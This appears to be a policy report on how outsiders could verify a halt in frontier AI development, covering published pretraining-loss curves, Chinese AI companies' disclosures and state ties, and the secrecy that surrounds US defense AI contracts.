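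Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Engineers give the model the beginning of a text and look up the probability it assigned to the token that really came next. They repeat this for every token, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on up to the last of N tokens. Loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The main figures from OpenAI's post come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens, which is a typical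 probability per token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

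Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI released many models in that time, but most of the improvement came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. The company's pretraining could therefore stall for years without a gap in releases, so release dates gave outsiders little hint of the stall.

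The cause of the recent acceleration is disputed. AI may now be speeding up OpenAI's research, or OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. This explanation fits the timing well, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it. The two explanations imply different futures, because a company that was catching up should slow down again once it has caught up.

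The measurements also have problems. OpenAI admits that it had little test data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If each new token contained 10% more text, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as before would have a 10% higher loss per token, because the same total loss would be divided among fewer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, some real progress in those years may be missing from the chart.

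OpenAI measured its models on code from its private codebase. This helps keep the test text out of the training data, but it also means that outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the text. The figures also describe models before their later training, and companies rarely let anyone use models in that state.

### Anthropic's figures and Kaplan's objections

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI's post. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's disclosure but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not the loss figures.

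Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the examples, scored on an index of general capability called AECI:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.

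Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the figure. For example, a company close to a limit might train on less code of the kind used in the test to make its model look weaker than it is. A limit on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models with the same loss and found that their capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a company that honestly kept its loss constant for a year under a limit on loss could still make about six months of ordinary progress. Ivanov is unsure that closed models do, especially if the limit left companies with no other way to improve.

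OpenAI's loss record shows a sudden acceleration in progress, but two broader capability indexes show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesized that the difference arises because some models benefit more than others from writing longer answers.

A published loss curve would be most useful for checking a halt if the company had promised to stop improving its pretraining. If the company then published a lower loss, it would be admitting that it had continued. A flat curve would be much weaker evidence that it had stopped, because a company that broke its promise could leave the new model off the chart.

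### What disclosure gives to rivals

Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this disadvantage. The case for publishing is that it lets governments and other developers react to progress before it reaches a product. OpenAI's record included an internal model that customers had never used, and METR published its analysis within two days.

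Disclosure can also encourage more disclosure. On November 30 Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their figures. Kaplan did so four days later and described this as "responding in kind". One exchange between two companies whose leaders had already called for a slowdown is weak evidence that a developer opposed to limits would do the same.

OpenAI's chart shows when each model appeared but not how much compute its training took, which Raschka would have liked to see. Without that figure, a competitor can't tell whether OpenAI found better methods or just used more chips. The omission protects OpenAI's methods, but it also makes the record less useful to an inspector checking a halt, who would want to know the same thing.

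Anthropic has revealed a little more about compute. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and 10,000 could do so in 289 days. Governments need to know this because a limit of 10²⁷ operations, as in two of the proposals described earlier, would have allowed all of those models. But the disclosure would also encourage anyone planning a covert project who might otherwise have thought a competitive model needed a much larger site.

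Even a number that reveals no methods can speed up a rival by showing that something is possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg write that people had assumed an atomic bomb was out of reach for the foreseeable future until secret reports suggested otherwise, and that these reports increased the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear scientists. OpenAI's claim that a loss of about 0.76 brought groundbreaking mathematics could have a similar effect on a government that had not yet decided to build frontier AI. Companies already building it probably learn less from the claim, since they can see OpenAI's products and published results. Silence would not necessarily keep a government from starting, because it might draw the same conclusion from missing papers as Flyorov did.

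## Chinese AI companies, between private firm and state program

China's leading AI developers compete for customers, poach each other's researchers and sell shares to investors, much as American companies do. In one respect they reveal more, because anyone can download many of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic only sell access to theirs. But Chinese law obliges them to help the intelligence services on request, and foreigners have few ways to learn what officials have requested, even when much else about a company is public.

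*Red Lines*, a CNAS study (Remler 2026), lists seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. DeepSeek is the most useful case because it has published detailed papers, outsiders have argued about them for two years, and its ownership changed substantially in 2026.

### Models that anyone can download

In February 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5 with open weights, meaning that it published the file of the model's parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and Remler places it just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. The table compares what outsiders can learn from open weights with what they can learn from paid access over the internet.

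| What an outsider wants to know | From a downloaded model | From paid access |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Exact | A guess from speed and price |
| Capabilities | Any test, repeated at any time | Any test the provider allows, while access lasts |
| Type of chip used in training | Sometimes, from traces in the parameters | No |
| Compute used in training | An estimate, if the developer also reports the amount of training data | A much rougher estimate |
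| Whether the developer has a stronger model | No | No |

A release also doesn't show when training ended. If a Chinese company promised to stop large training runs and published a new model a month later, it might have trained that model before the promise.

Someone also has to examine the models. According to Remler, the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each weeks or months after the model came out.

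### Share offerings in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong one day apart in January 2026. By June the market valued Zhipu at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Both companies had to publish a prospectus with several years of accounts. Zhipu's shows that it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, seven times its revenue, with about 70% going to computing services. At the $1.50 to $2.50 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic that year, the computing share would have rented between 10,000 and 16,000 H100-equivalents for the full year. This estimate is rough because Zhipu may have paid different prices in China.

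Hong Kong requires listed companies to report results every six months, while American ones report every three. If Zhipu stopped large training runs in January, its published accounts might not show it until the end of August. Even so, foreigners can learn more about Zhipu's research spending than about Google DeepMind's.

### What DeepSeek disclosed and what remained in dispute

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. High-Flyer already owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, a stock that only four other Chinese companies could match, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

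In a December 2024 paper, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. At an assumed $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. The paper also gave the size of the cluster (2,048 chips), the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the model's design, in which only 37 billion of 671 billion parameters are used for each token.

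Outsiders can use these numbers to check the claim for consistency. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Dividing by the reported chip time gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, slightly below the rate assumed for an H100 in earlier examples. The claim is therefore plausible, though a company could have fabricated consistent numbers. The run would have taken about 57 days and stayed well under a limit of 10²⁵ operations.

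In January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper explaining the reinforcement learning method behind R1, a reasoning model built on V3. In a version published in the journal Nature that September, DeepSeek put the cost of this extra training at $294,000 and acknowledged that it had used A100s for earlier experiments. The papers also mark which of their authors have left the company. CSIS rejects the suggestion that the results were Chinese propaganda, because researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of them.

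The dispute was mostly about what the papers left out. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, cited anonymous sources for its claim that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s (a much slower chip for the Chinese market), besides their A100s. It estimated that they had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is 292 times the cost DeepSeek gave for V3, but DeepSeek counted only the rental value of one final run and stated in its paper that it had excluded earlier research and experiments.

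If SemiAnalysis was right, DeepSeek's H100s and H800s alone could have supplied 175 million hours of chip time a year, of which the published V3 run used 1.6%. An outsider who knew everything about V3 would still not have known what DeepSeek did with the rest.

The H100s also matter because the United States has never allowed their sale to China, so DeepSeek would have had a motive to hide them. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of V3's design choices make sense only if the connections between chips are slow, as they are with H800s. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for V3, but it doesn't rule out that the company also had H100s. Suspicion about restricted chips has continued, most recently because of the Blackwell traces in models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers released in 2026.

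### Why Americans were surprised

When DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store in January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call". CSIS argues that DeepSeek's efficiency gain was in line with earlier trends, and that the surprise was that it came from a Chinese laboratory.

American officials had also misjudged their own export controls. According to CSIS's government sources, officials expected the October 2022 rules to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that complied. But Nvidia could slow down finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses on them, and it soon sold large numbers of modified chips to China legally. Officials understood the mistake by December 2022 but didn't correct it until October 2023.

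All of this could be inferred from public information. Nvidia disclosed its sales to China, DeepSeek had described many of its methods in a May 2024 paper on its V2 model, and the Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it wanted world-leading AI by 2025. Better access to Chinese records would not have helped people who weren't reading what was public. Some intelligence analysts may have read it and drawn the right conclusion in private.

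### Who owns DeepSeek now

Until 2026 DeepSeek had no outside investors. It then raised money twice within five months.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Value of the company afterwards | 350 to 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest contributors | Founder Liang Wenfeng, about 20 billion yuan | Tencent and the battery maker CATL, 10 billion yuan each |
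| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

The figures for state investors' shares come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. State investors in the second round included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. State investors put up a much larger share of the money in this round than in the first, but they still own little of the company. The vehicle that holds all the second-round investors' shares owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, and state investors' part of that stake amounts to about 4.7% of the company.

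Investors in both of DeepSeek's funding rounds put their money into partnerships without voting rights, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The only exception was the national AI fund, which stayed outside this arrangement in the first round. Its 980 million yuan would have bought about 0.25% of the company.

A small stake can give the state more influence than its size suggests. In 2021, a state-backed company took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese unit and gained a seat on the unit's board. The national fund's stake in DeepSeek therefore deserves attention, though it doesn't prove that the state controls the company.

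DeepSeek had not disclosed any of this when Chinese reporters found the second-round investors in company registration records, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. A prospectus would give outsiders their first audited figures for DeepSeek's spending.

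### Legal duties and closed records

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" intelligence work. According to Remler, 2023 rules on generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Companies must also register AI products and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the party.

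The party's constitution also calls for a branch in any company where three or more party members work. The Company Law, whose latest revision took effect in July 2024, requires companies to support the branch's activities. People outside a company seldom find out whether its branch does little more than organize study sessions or passes on officials' wishes.

Foreigners have also lost some of their access to people and records. In early 2023 Wind, a Shanghai data provider, stopped giving some foreign clients company registration details, and CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended part of its service abroad. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The next month, journalists reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

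Travel limits make forbidden work harder to expose, because researchers who can't leave have fewer chances to talk to foreigners or to defect. The limits aren't a sign of such work, since they protect trade secrets. Limits on access to records have done less damage than they might have. Foreign analysts could read the names of DeepSeek's investors in English within days, but they depended on Chinese reporters who had access to the records and permission to publish.

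### What a military tie proves

The most systematic public study of Chinese data centers' links to the armed forces is Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). Strider sells intelligence about foreign risks to companies and governments, and SCSP is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness. They identified 207 AI data centers, then screened 856 organizations that own, run or equip them, including parent companies. At least 88, or about 10%, had a documented tie of one of three kinds:

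- 59 had ties to the armed forces, for example as registered suppliers.
- 53 had ties to the defense industry, such as sales to a state arms maker.
- 29 had ties to an organization on a US restricted list, as its owner, subsidiary, supplier or customer.

Some organizations appear in more than one group. The underlying data are partly proprietary, so readers can't easily check individual cases.

A tie shows that two organizations have dealt with each other, not that a particular data center does military work, let alone that anyone trains models there in secret. Beijing Sinnet, for instance, is a registered military supplier, but it also operates Amazon's cloud service in Beijing. Of 25 data center owners, operators and suppliers that had worked with military-linked institutes on AI research since 2017, 18 had also worked on AI research with organizations in the United States or its close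 allies.

If four of the 856 organizations were hosting forbidden training, and three of those four had a documented tie, then 3.4% of the 88 organizations with ties would be hosting it, compared with 0.5% of all 856. That would be a reason to check those 88 first, but not to accuse them.

The absence of a tie also proves little. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center advertises services for drones and automated military operations. Two state-owned companies, neither of them on an American restricted list, set it up with Huawei.

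The study's figures for computing power are also uncertain. It found advertised capacities for 94 operating centers, totaling about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That would match the peak speed of about 350,000 H100s if the centers quoted speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, or about twice as many if they quoted 32-bit speeds. Strider and SCSP often couldn't tell which precision a center had used.

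Zhipu is hard to classify as either a private firm or part of a state program. It has shareholders in Hong Kong and publishes audited accounts. It is also a registered military supplier, and the US Commerce Department put it on a restricted list in January 2025. Strider and SCSP found no direct evidence that the armed forces were using its language models.

### Military procurement notices

The Chinese military publishes many of its requests for bids and contract awards. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organizations. Most of the repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, so a search limited to state-owned arms makers would miss much of the military's AI work.

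In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that procurement records of China's armed forces and related bodies mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the count. If it is right, it shows that military buyers were interested in DeepSeek's models, which they could download without asking the company. Strider and SCSP report that Huaru, a listed Chinese company, has connected its military AI system to a DeepSeek model, and that another Chinese military system, Tianji, uses a leading American model as one of its foundations. Such use does not show that a model's developer, whether DeepSeek or the American company, works for the Chinese army.

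A notice in which the armed forces hired DeepSeek to train a model for them would be much more significant. But they would probably classify such a contract, and they show classified notices only to approved suppliers. Published notices are more useful for finding routine purchases than for detecting the secret frontier project a rival might worry about.

### The case that these are ordinary competitors

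Many observers think foreigners exaggerate how much the Chinese state directs these companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that policy researchers at technology companies helped shape China's AI rules, along with academics, journalists and mid-level officials. Companies that argue with regulators over rules have some independence from the state.

DeepSeek often behaves like any other startup. It had only about 300 employees in September 2026, according to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026), and was hiring 150 more after losing researchers to ByteDance and Xiaomi. 智东西 reports that it raised more than planned partly because Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. Liang put up about two fifths of the first round himself, which helped him keep control. Jiang had heard earlier speculation that a state chip fund would lead that round.

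This evidence is fairly convincing about how the companies behave from day to day. It is less informative about what would happen if the government wanted something badly, because officials who can rely on Remler's laws don't need to use them often. Both matter when judging a halt, since competition makes it unlikely that a Chinese company would stop on its own while its rivals continued, but the law lets the government stop all of them or take over their work.

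### Who could see a Chinese halt

The government can observe its companies in ways that foreigners can't.

| Trace | What the Chinese government can see | What an analyst abroad can see |
|---|---|---|
| Public products | Registration and a security assessment before launch | The product, and often a paper |
| Models kept inside a company | Whatever officials ask for | Hints and leaks |
| Shareholders | Complete registration records | Chinese news reports and some records |
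| Electricity use | Meter readings from state-owned grid companies | Estimates from satellite images |
| Staff | Social insurance and travel records | Lists of authors on papers |
| Military contracts | All of them | Published notices |

In practice officials may know less than this, since the information is spread among many agencies and they have to know what to ask. American senators seem to take that possibility seriously, since in one bill they ask for an analysis of what the Communist Party is doing to understand advanced AI better and "reduce strategic surprise".

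If DeepSeek announced that it had stopped all large training runs, one of at least three possible explanations would be that Liang had decided to stop. In that case, Alibaba, Moonshot and the others would probably continue theirs, and some of DeepSeek's researchers would soon join those companies.

If the government instead ordered the halt, several competitors would probably stop at about the same time, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. An ordered halt could be as real as a voluntary one, and more useful to another government because it could cover every developer. But officials could also end it with an unpublished order.

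The third explanation is that the work had moved to a state program. Foreigners would find this very hard to rule out, because DeepSeek's records could be entirely accurate. Its spending would fall, its clusters would sit idle, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that the company had stopped the work. This differs from Biopreparat, which hid weapons work inside a civilian organization, because the work would no longer be at the civilian company.

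A move would leave traces elsewhere. Well-known researchers would disappear from DeepSeek without joining a competitor, and chips would go to a new site or a new tenant. But DeepSeek is small, so only a few dozen people might need to move. A cluster like the one that trained V3 would draw about three megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably, though training a model to match today's best would take far more power.

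A foreign government should therefore ask for evidence that a Chinese company has stopped and evidence of where its people and chips have gone. The Chinese government could supply much of that evidence, and would be the obvious suspect if it refused.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access to models over the internet. The draft exempts technology that companies have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

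The strictest part of the draft is an outright ban on some exports. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover core technology for large models trained on key sensitive national data, and for agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information systems. Developers would be unlikely to release such systems even without a ban. Their inclusion on the list suggests that officials expect them to exist, though regulators sometimes list a technology before anyone has built it.

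The rules are still a draft, but companies have had to register some technology transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). Trivium China, a research firm, has discussed reports that the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controls that could change how companies release model weights.

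The effect would depend on how quickly officials grant licenses. If they approved almost every open release within days, outsiders would lose very little. If they were slow or refused to license the best models, outsiders could still test Chinese models over the internet, but they could no longer count the parameters or look for traces of restricted chips.

A gap in releases would also be weaker evidence that a developer had stopped work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer has announced a halt, an observer is 50% confident that it is real, and a real halt would always stop open releases. If one in ten developers that were still working would also go six months without an open release, six months of silence should raise the observer's confidence to 91%. If licensing delays raised that share to four in ten, confidence should rise to only 71%. The commerce ministry would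 know from license applications which companies had a new model to release, but foreigners would not.

Licensing would also weaken the best sign of an ordered halt in training, which is several companies ceasing to release models in the same month. They might instead be waiting for the same office to approve their releases.

### An annual American report on Chinese AI

Two US senators, Jon Husted and Mark Warner, have proposed that the American government collect this kind of information regularly. Their 2026 bill, the *China AI Power Report Act*, would require the secretaries of commerce and state to report to Congress within 180 days of its passage, and then every year for three years.

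For the most important Chinese models, the reports would have to estimate the number of parameters, the compute used in training, and the type, number and location of the chips. They would also cover the computing capacity of the five most capable Chinese organizations, the locations of major data centers, public funding, and how many restricted chips had reached China. Each report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The bill requires only three subjects to stay in the public part: how many AI chips China made in the past year, how many it is likely to make in the next, and how far Chinese AI technology has spread abroad. The locations of data centers and the compute used for each model could therefore go into the annex.

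A yearly report would come too late to catch a violation, since DeepSeek could have trained V3 six times between reports. It would be more useful as a baseline, because an official who already knew roughly how many chips each Chinese company had, and where, would be much more likely to notice if some chips later went missing.

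## What disappears from view when AI companies take on defense work

If DeepSeek announced a halt, foreigners would have to ask whether its work had moved to a Chinese state program. A Chinese official watching OpenAI or Google has a similar problem, because both companies supply models to the US armed forces and some of that work is secret.

A company that takes on defense work can become harder to observe in stages. The table lists six stages in rough order, though a company may skip some or stop at any of them.

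| Stage | Public traces that vanish | Public traces that remain | Who can see more than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open contract | None | Everything, plus the award notice | Contracting officials, and anyone who obtains their records |
| Model on classified networks | Who uses the model, how much and for what | Products, accounts and training sites | Military users and cleared engineers |
| Training on classified data | The resulting model and its test scores | The commercial model it started from | The agency that owns the data |
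| Cleared staff in separate teams | Papers, talks and frank former employees | Job advertisements that require a clearance | Government security officers |
| Computing on government land | Some local permits and utility records | Buildings, substations and heat | The agency that controls the site |
| Government-led project | Company accounts, releases and questions from investors | Huge purchases of chips and power, and the absence of well-known researchers | The White House, cleared officials and some members of Congress |

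An open contract makes a company slightly easier to observe. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but not from companies. A journalist can therefore request the Pentagon's records of its dealings with a company.

Putting a finished model on a classified network hides how the armed forces use it, but the company still trains its models at its commercial sites. Training a model on classified data hides the model itself. The model can memorize and repeat parts of that data, so the government has to treat the model as classified too. Outsiders can't test it and may never learn that it exists.

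Cleared staff can go to prison for describing their work, even to colleagues without a clearance. An engineer who left a commercial laboratory might tell a new employer that a training run had never really stopped, but doing so would be much riskier for an engineer from a cleared team.

Some computing has already moved onto government land. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for nuclear weapons scientists and others to use. The same year, the Air Force offered companies more than 3,000 acres on five bases for AI data centers. A data center on a base may serve ordinary customers, but a foreign analyst would have more trouble confirming that than if it were on private land.

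### How far the four companies had gone by late 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces. At $2 an hour for each H100, $200 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or half of the trillion-parameter training run described earlier. Each contract was therefore too small to pay for a secret frontier project, even if the company had spent all the money on compute.

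The Pentagon then expanded the work to its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that eight companies signed agreements covering networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for information classified as Secret, and Level 7 is usually for more sensitive information. The Pentagon did not publish the contracts or their value.

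| Company | Classified networks | Other signs by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced an agreement in February 2026, and was one of the eight in May | ChatGPT in use on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system |
| Google | One of the eight in May | Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal |
| xAI | Reported agreement in February, and one of the eight in May as part of SpaceX | Grok in use on Maven |
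| Anthropic | In use before the others, but on the way out | In court over its designation as a security risk |

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the official in charge, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers.

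The public learned a good deal about these arrangements because the two sides fell out. Michael admitted, for instance, that the Pentagon had been relying on a single model. The public learned about Junkers' Russian factory in much the same way, after the company quarreled with the German army.

The next stage, training on classified data, was still a plan when last reported. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would own the data, and only cleared employees would have access. The Pentagon intended to try the method on unclassified data first. No public evidence shows whether the classified training has begun.

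There is also no public evidence that the armed forces have a better model than the ones on sale. Michael wanted several suppliers because any one of them might fall behind the frontier, which fits the January strategy's description of a government that buys its models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that GenAI.mil got its second and third commercial models only at the end of August. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but the official was comparing Claude with an unclassified portal.

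Congress may also lack the information that the public lost. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to the defense secretary in July that the Pentagon had provided no details of the eight agreements beyond a clause allowing "lawful operational use". She also asked why the eight companies included Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Outsiders can at least test the commercial versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, but they had no Reflection model to test at the time.

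### What a lawsuit revealed

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under FOIA. The pages, many of them heavily redacted, show that all four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon. By September the government had released only one contract covering a classified network, OpenAI's.

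Another released document left doubt about what the parties had agreed. This updated version of OpenAI's July 2025 prototype contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed version. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI. A draft could easily mislead a foreign analyst trying to learn from such papers whether a company was training a military model.

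### Classification, public records and securities law

The American government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It normally cannot classify a discovery that a company makes with its own money, with exceptions for nuclear weapons and some patent applications. If the company makes the same discovery under a defense contract, officials can classify it, and employees who publish it may be committing a crime.

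FOIA does not require agencies to release properly classified records. Agencies can also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that they don't have to show that release would substantially harm the company's competitive position. For prototype contracts like those of July 2025, another law shields much of what companies submit from disclosure for five years. Agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists, which is known as a Glomar response.

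A released record may be so heavily redacted that it is worthless. When reporters asked about an Air Force test of generative AI that cost more than $100,000, they received whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*.

California's SB 53 also lets developers remove passages from the safety documents they publish when necessary to protect national security, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

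Listed companies face stricter rules, but these have gaps as well:

- **Small contracts.** A company must disclose a contract only if it matters to investors. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million in the third quarter of 2026, it would have made up about 1.2% of revenue.
- **Redacted contracts.** When a company does have to publish a contract, it can black out terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential. Since 2019 it has usually not needed permission in advance. For other information it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for confidential treatment.
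- **Classified facts.** SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings. An agency is supposed to supply a statement that information is missing because it is classified, so the omission can itself leave a trace.

Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act goes further, but people sometimes describe it too broadly, as permission for companies to hide anything in the name of national security. It lifts only the duties in the paragraph before it, section 13(b)(2), under which companies with publicly traded securities must keep accurate books and adequate internal accounting controls. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

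- The matter concerns the national security of the United States.
- The company is cooperating with the head of a federal department or agency responsible for such matters.
- That official has given a specific written directive, under authority from the president, and it sets out the facts that justify the exemption.
- The directive is less than a year old, or the official has renewed it in writing.

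Each October the official must send a summary of the directives to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate. The public doesn't normally see the directives or the summaries. In 2006, President George W. Bush assigned the president's role in this process to the director of national intelligence.

Under such a directive, Alphabet could record the cost of a secret training run as ordinary cloud expenses without breaking the bookkeeping rules. It would still have to publish quarterly accounts, and section 13(b)(3) would not exempt it from the separate laws against misleading investors, so the total spending it reported should be roughly right even if the breakdown was not. Outsiders already can't separate Google DeepMind's costs from the rest of Alphabet's, so they would hardly notice the mislabeling. OpenAI would not need the exemption as long as it had no publicly traded securities.

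### Safety measures that the public can't read

Secrecy has also spread to the government's oversight of ordinary commercial models. In August 2026, the White House was privately working out safety measures with AI companies. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while companies proposed ways to keep their federal contracts. Two days later, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) wrote that the new process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, although many details were confidential.

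The result was a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The administration finalized it that month but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the framework specifies when companies should delay or stop work, outsiders need to read it to know what a company has promised.

The small federal center that assesses new AI models also became less open. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had staff reporting to the White House.

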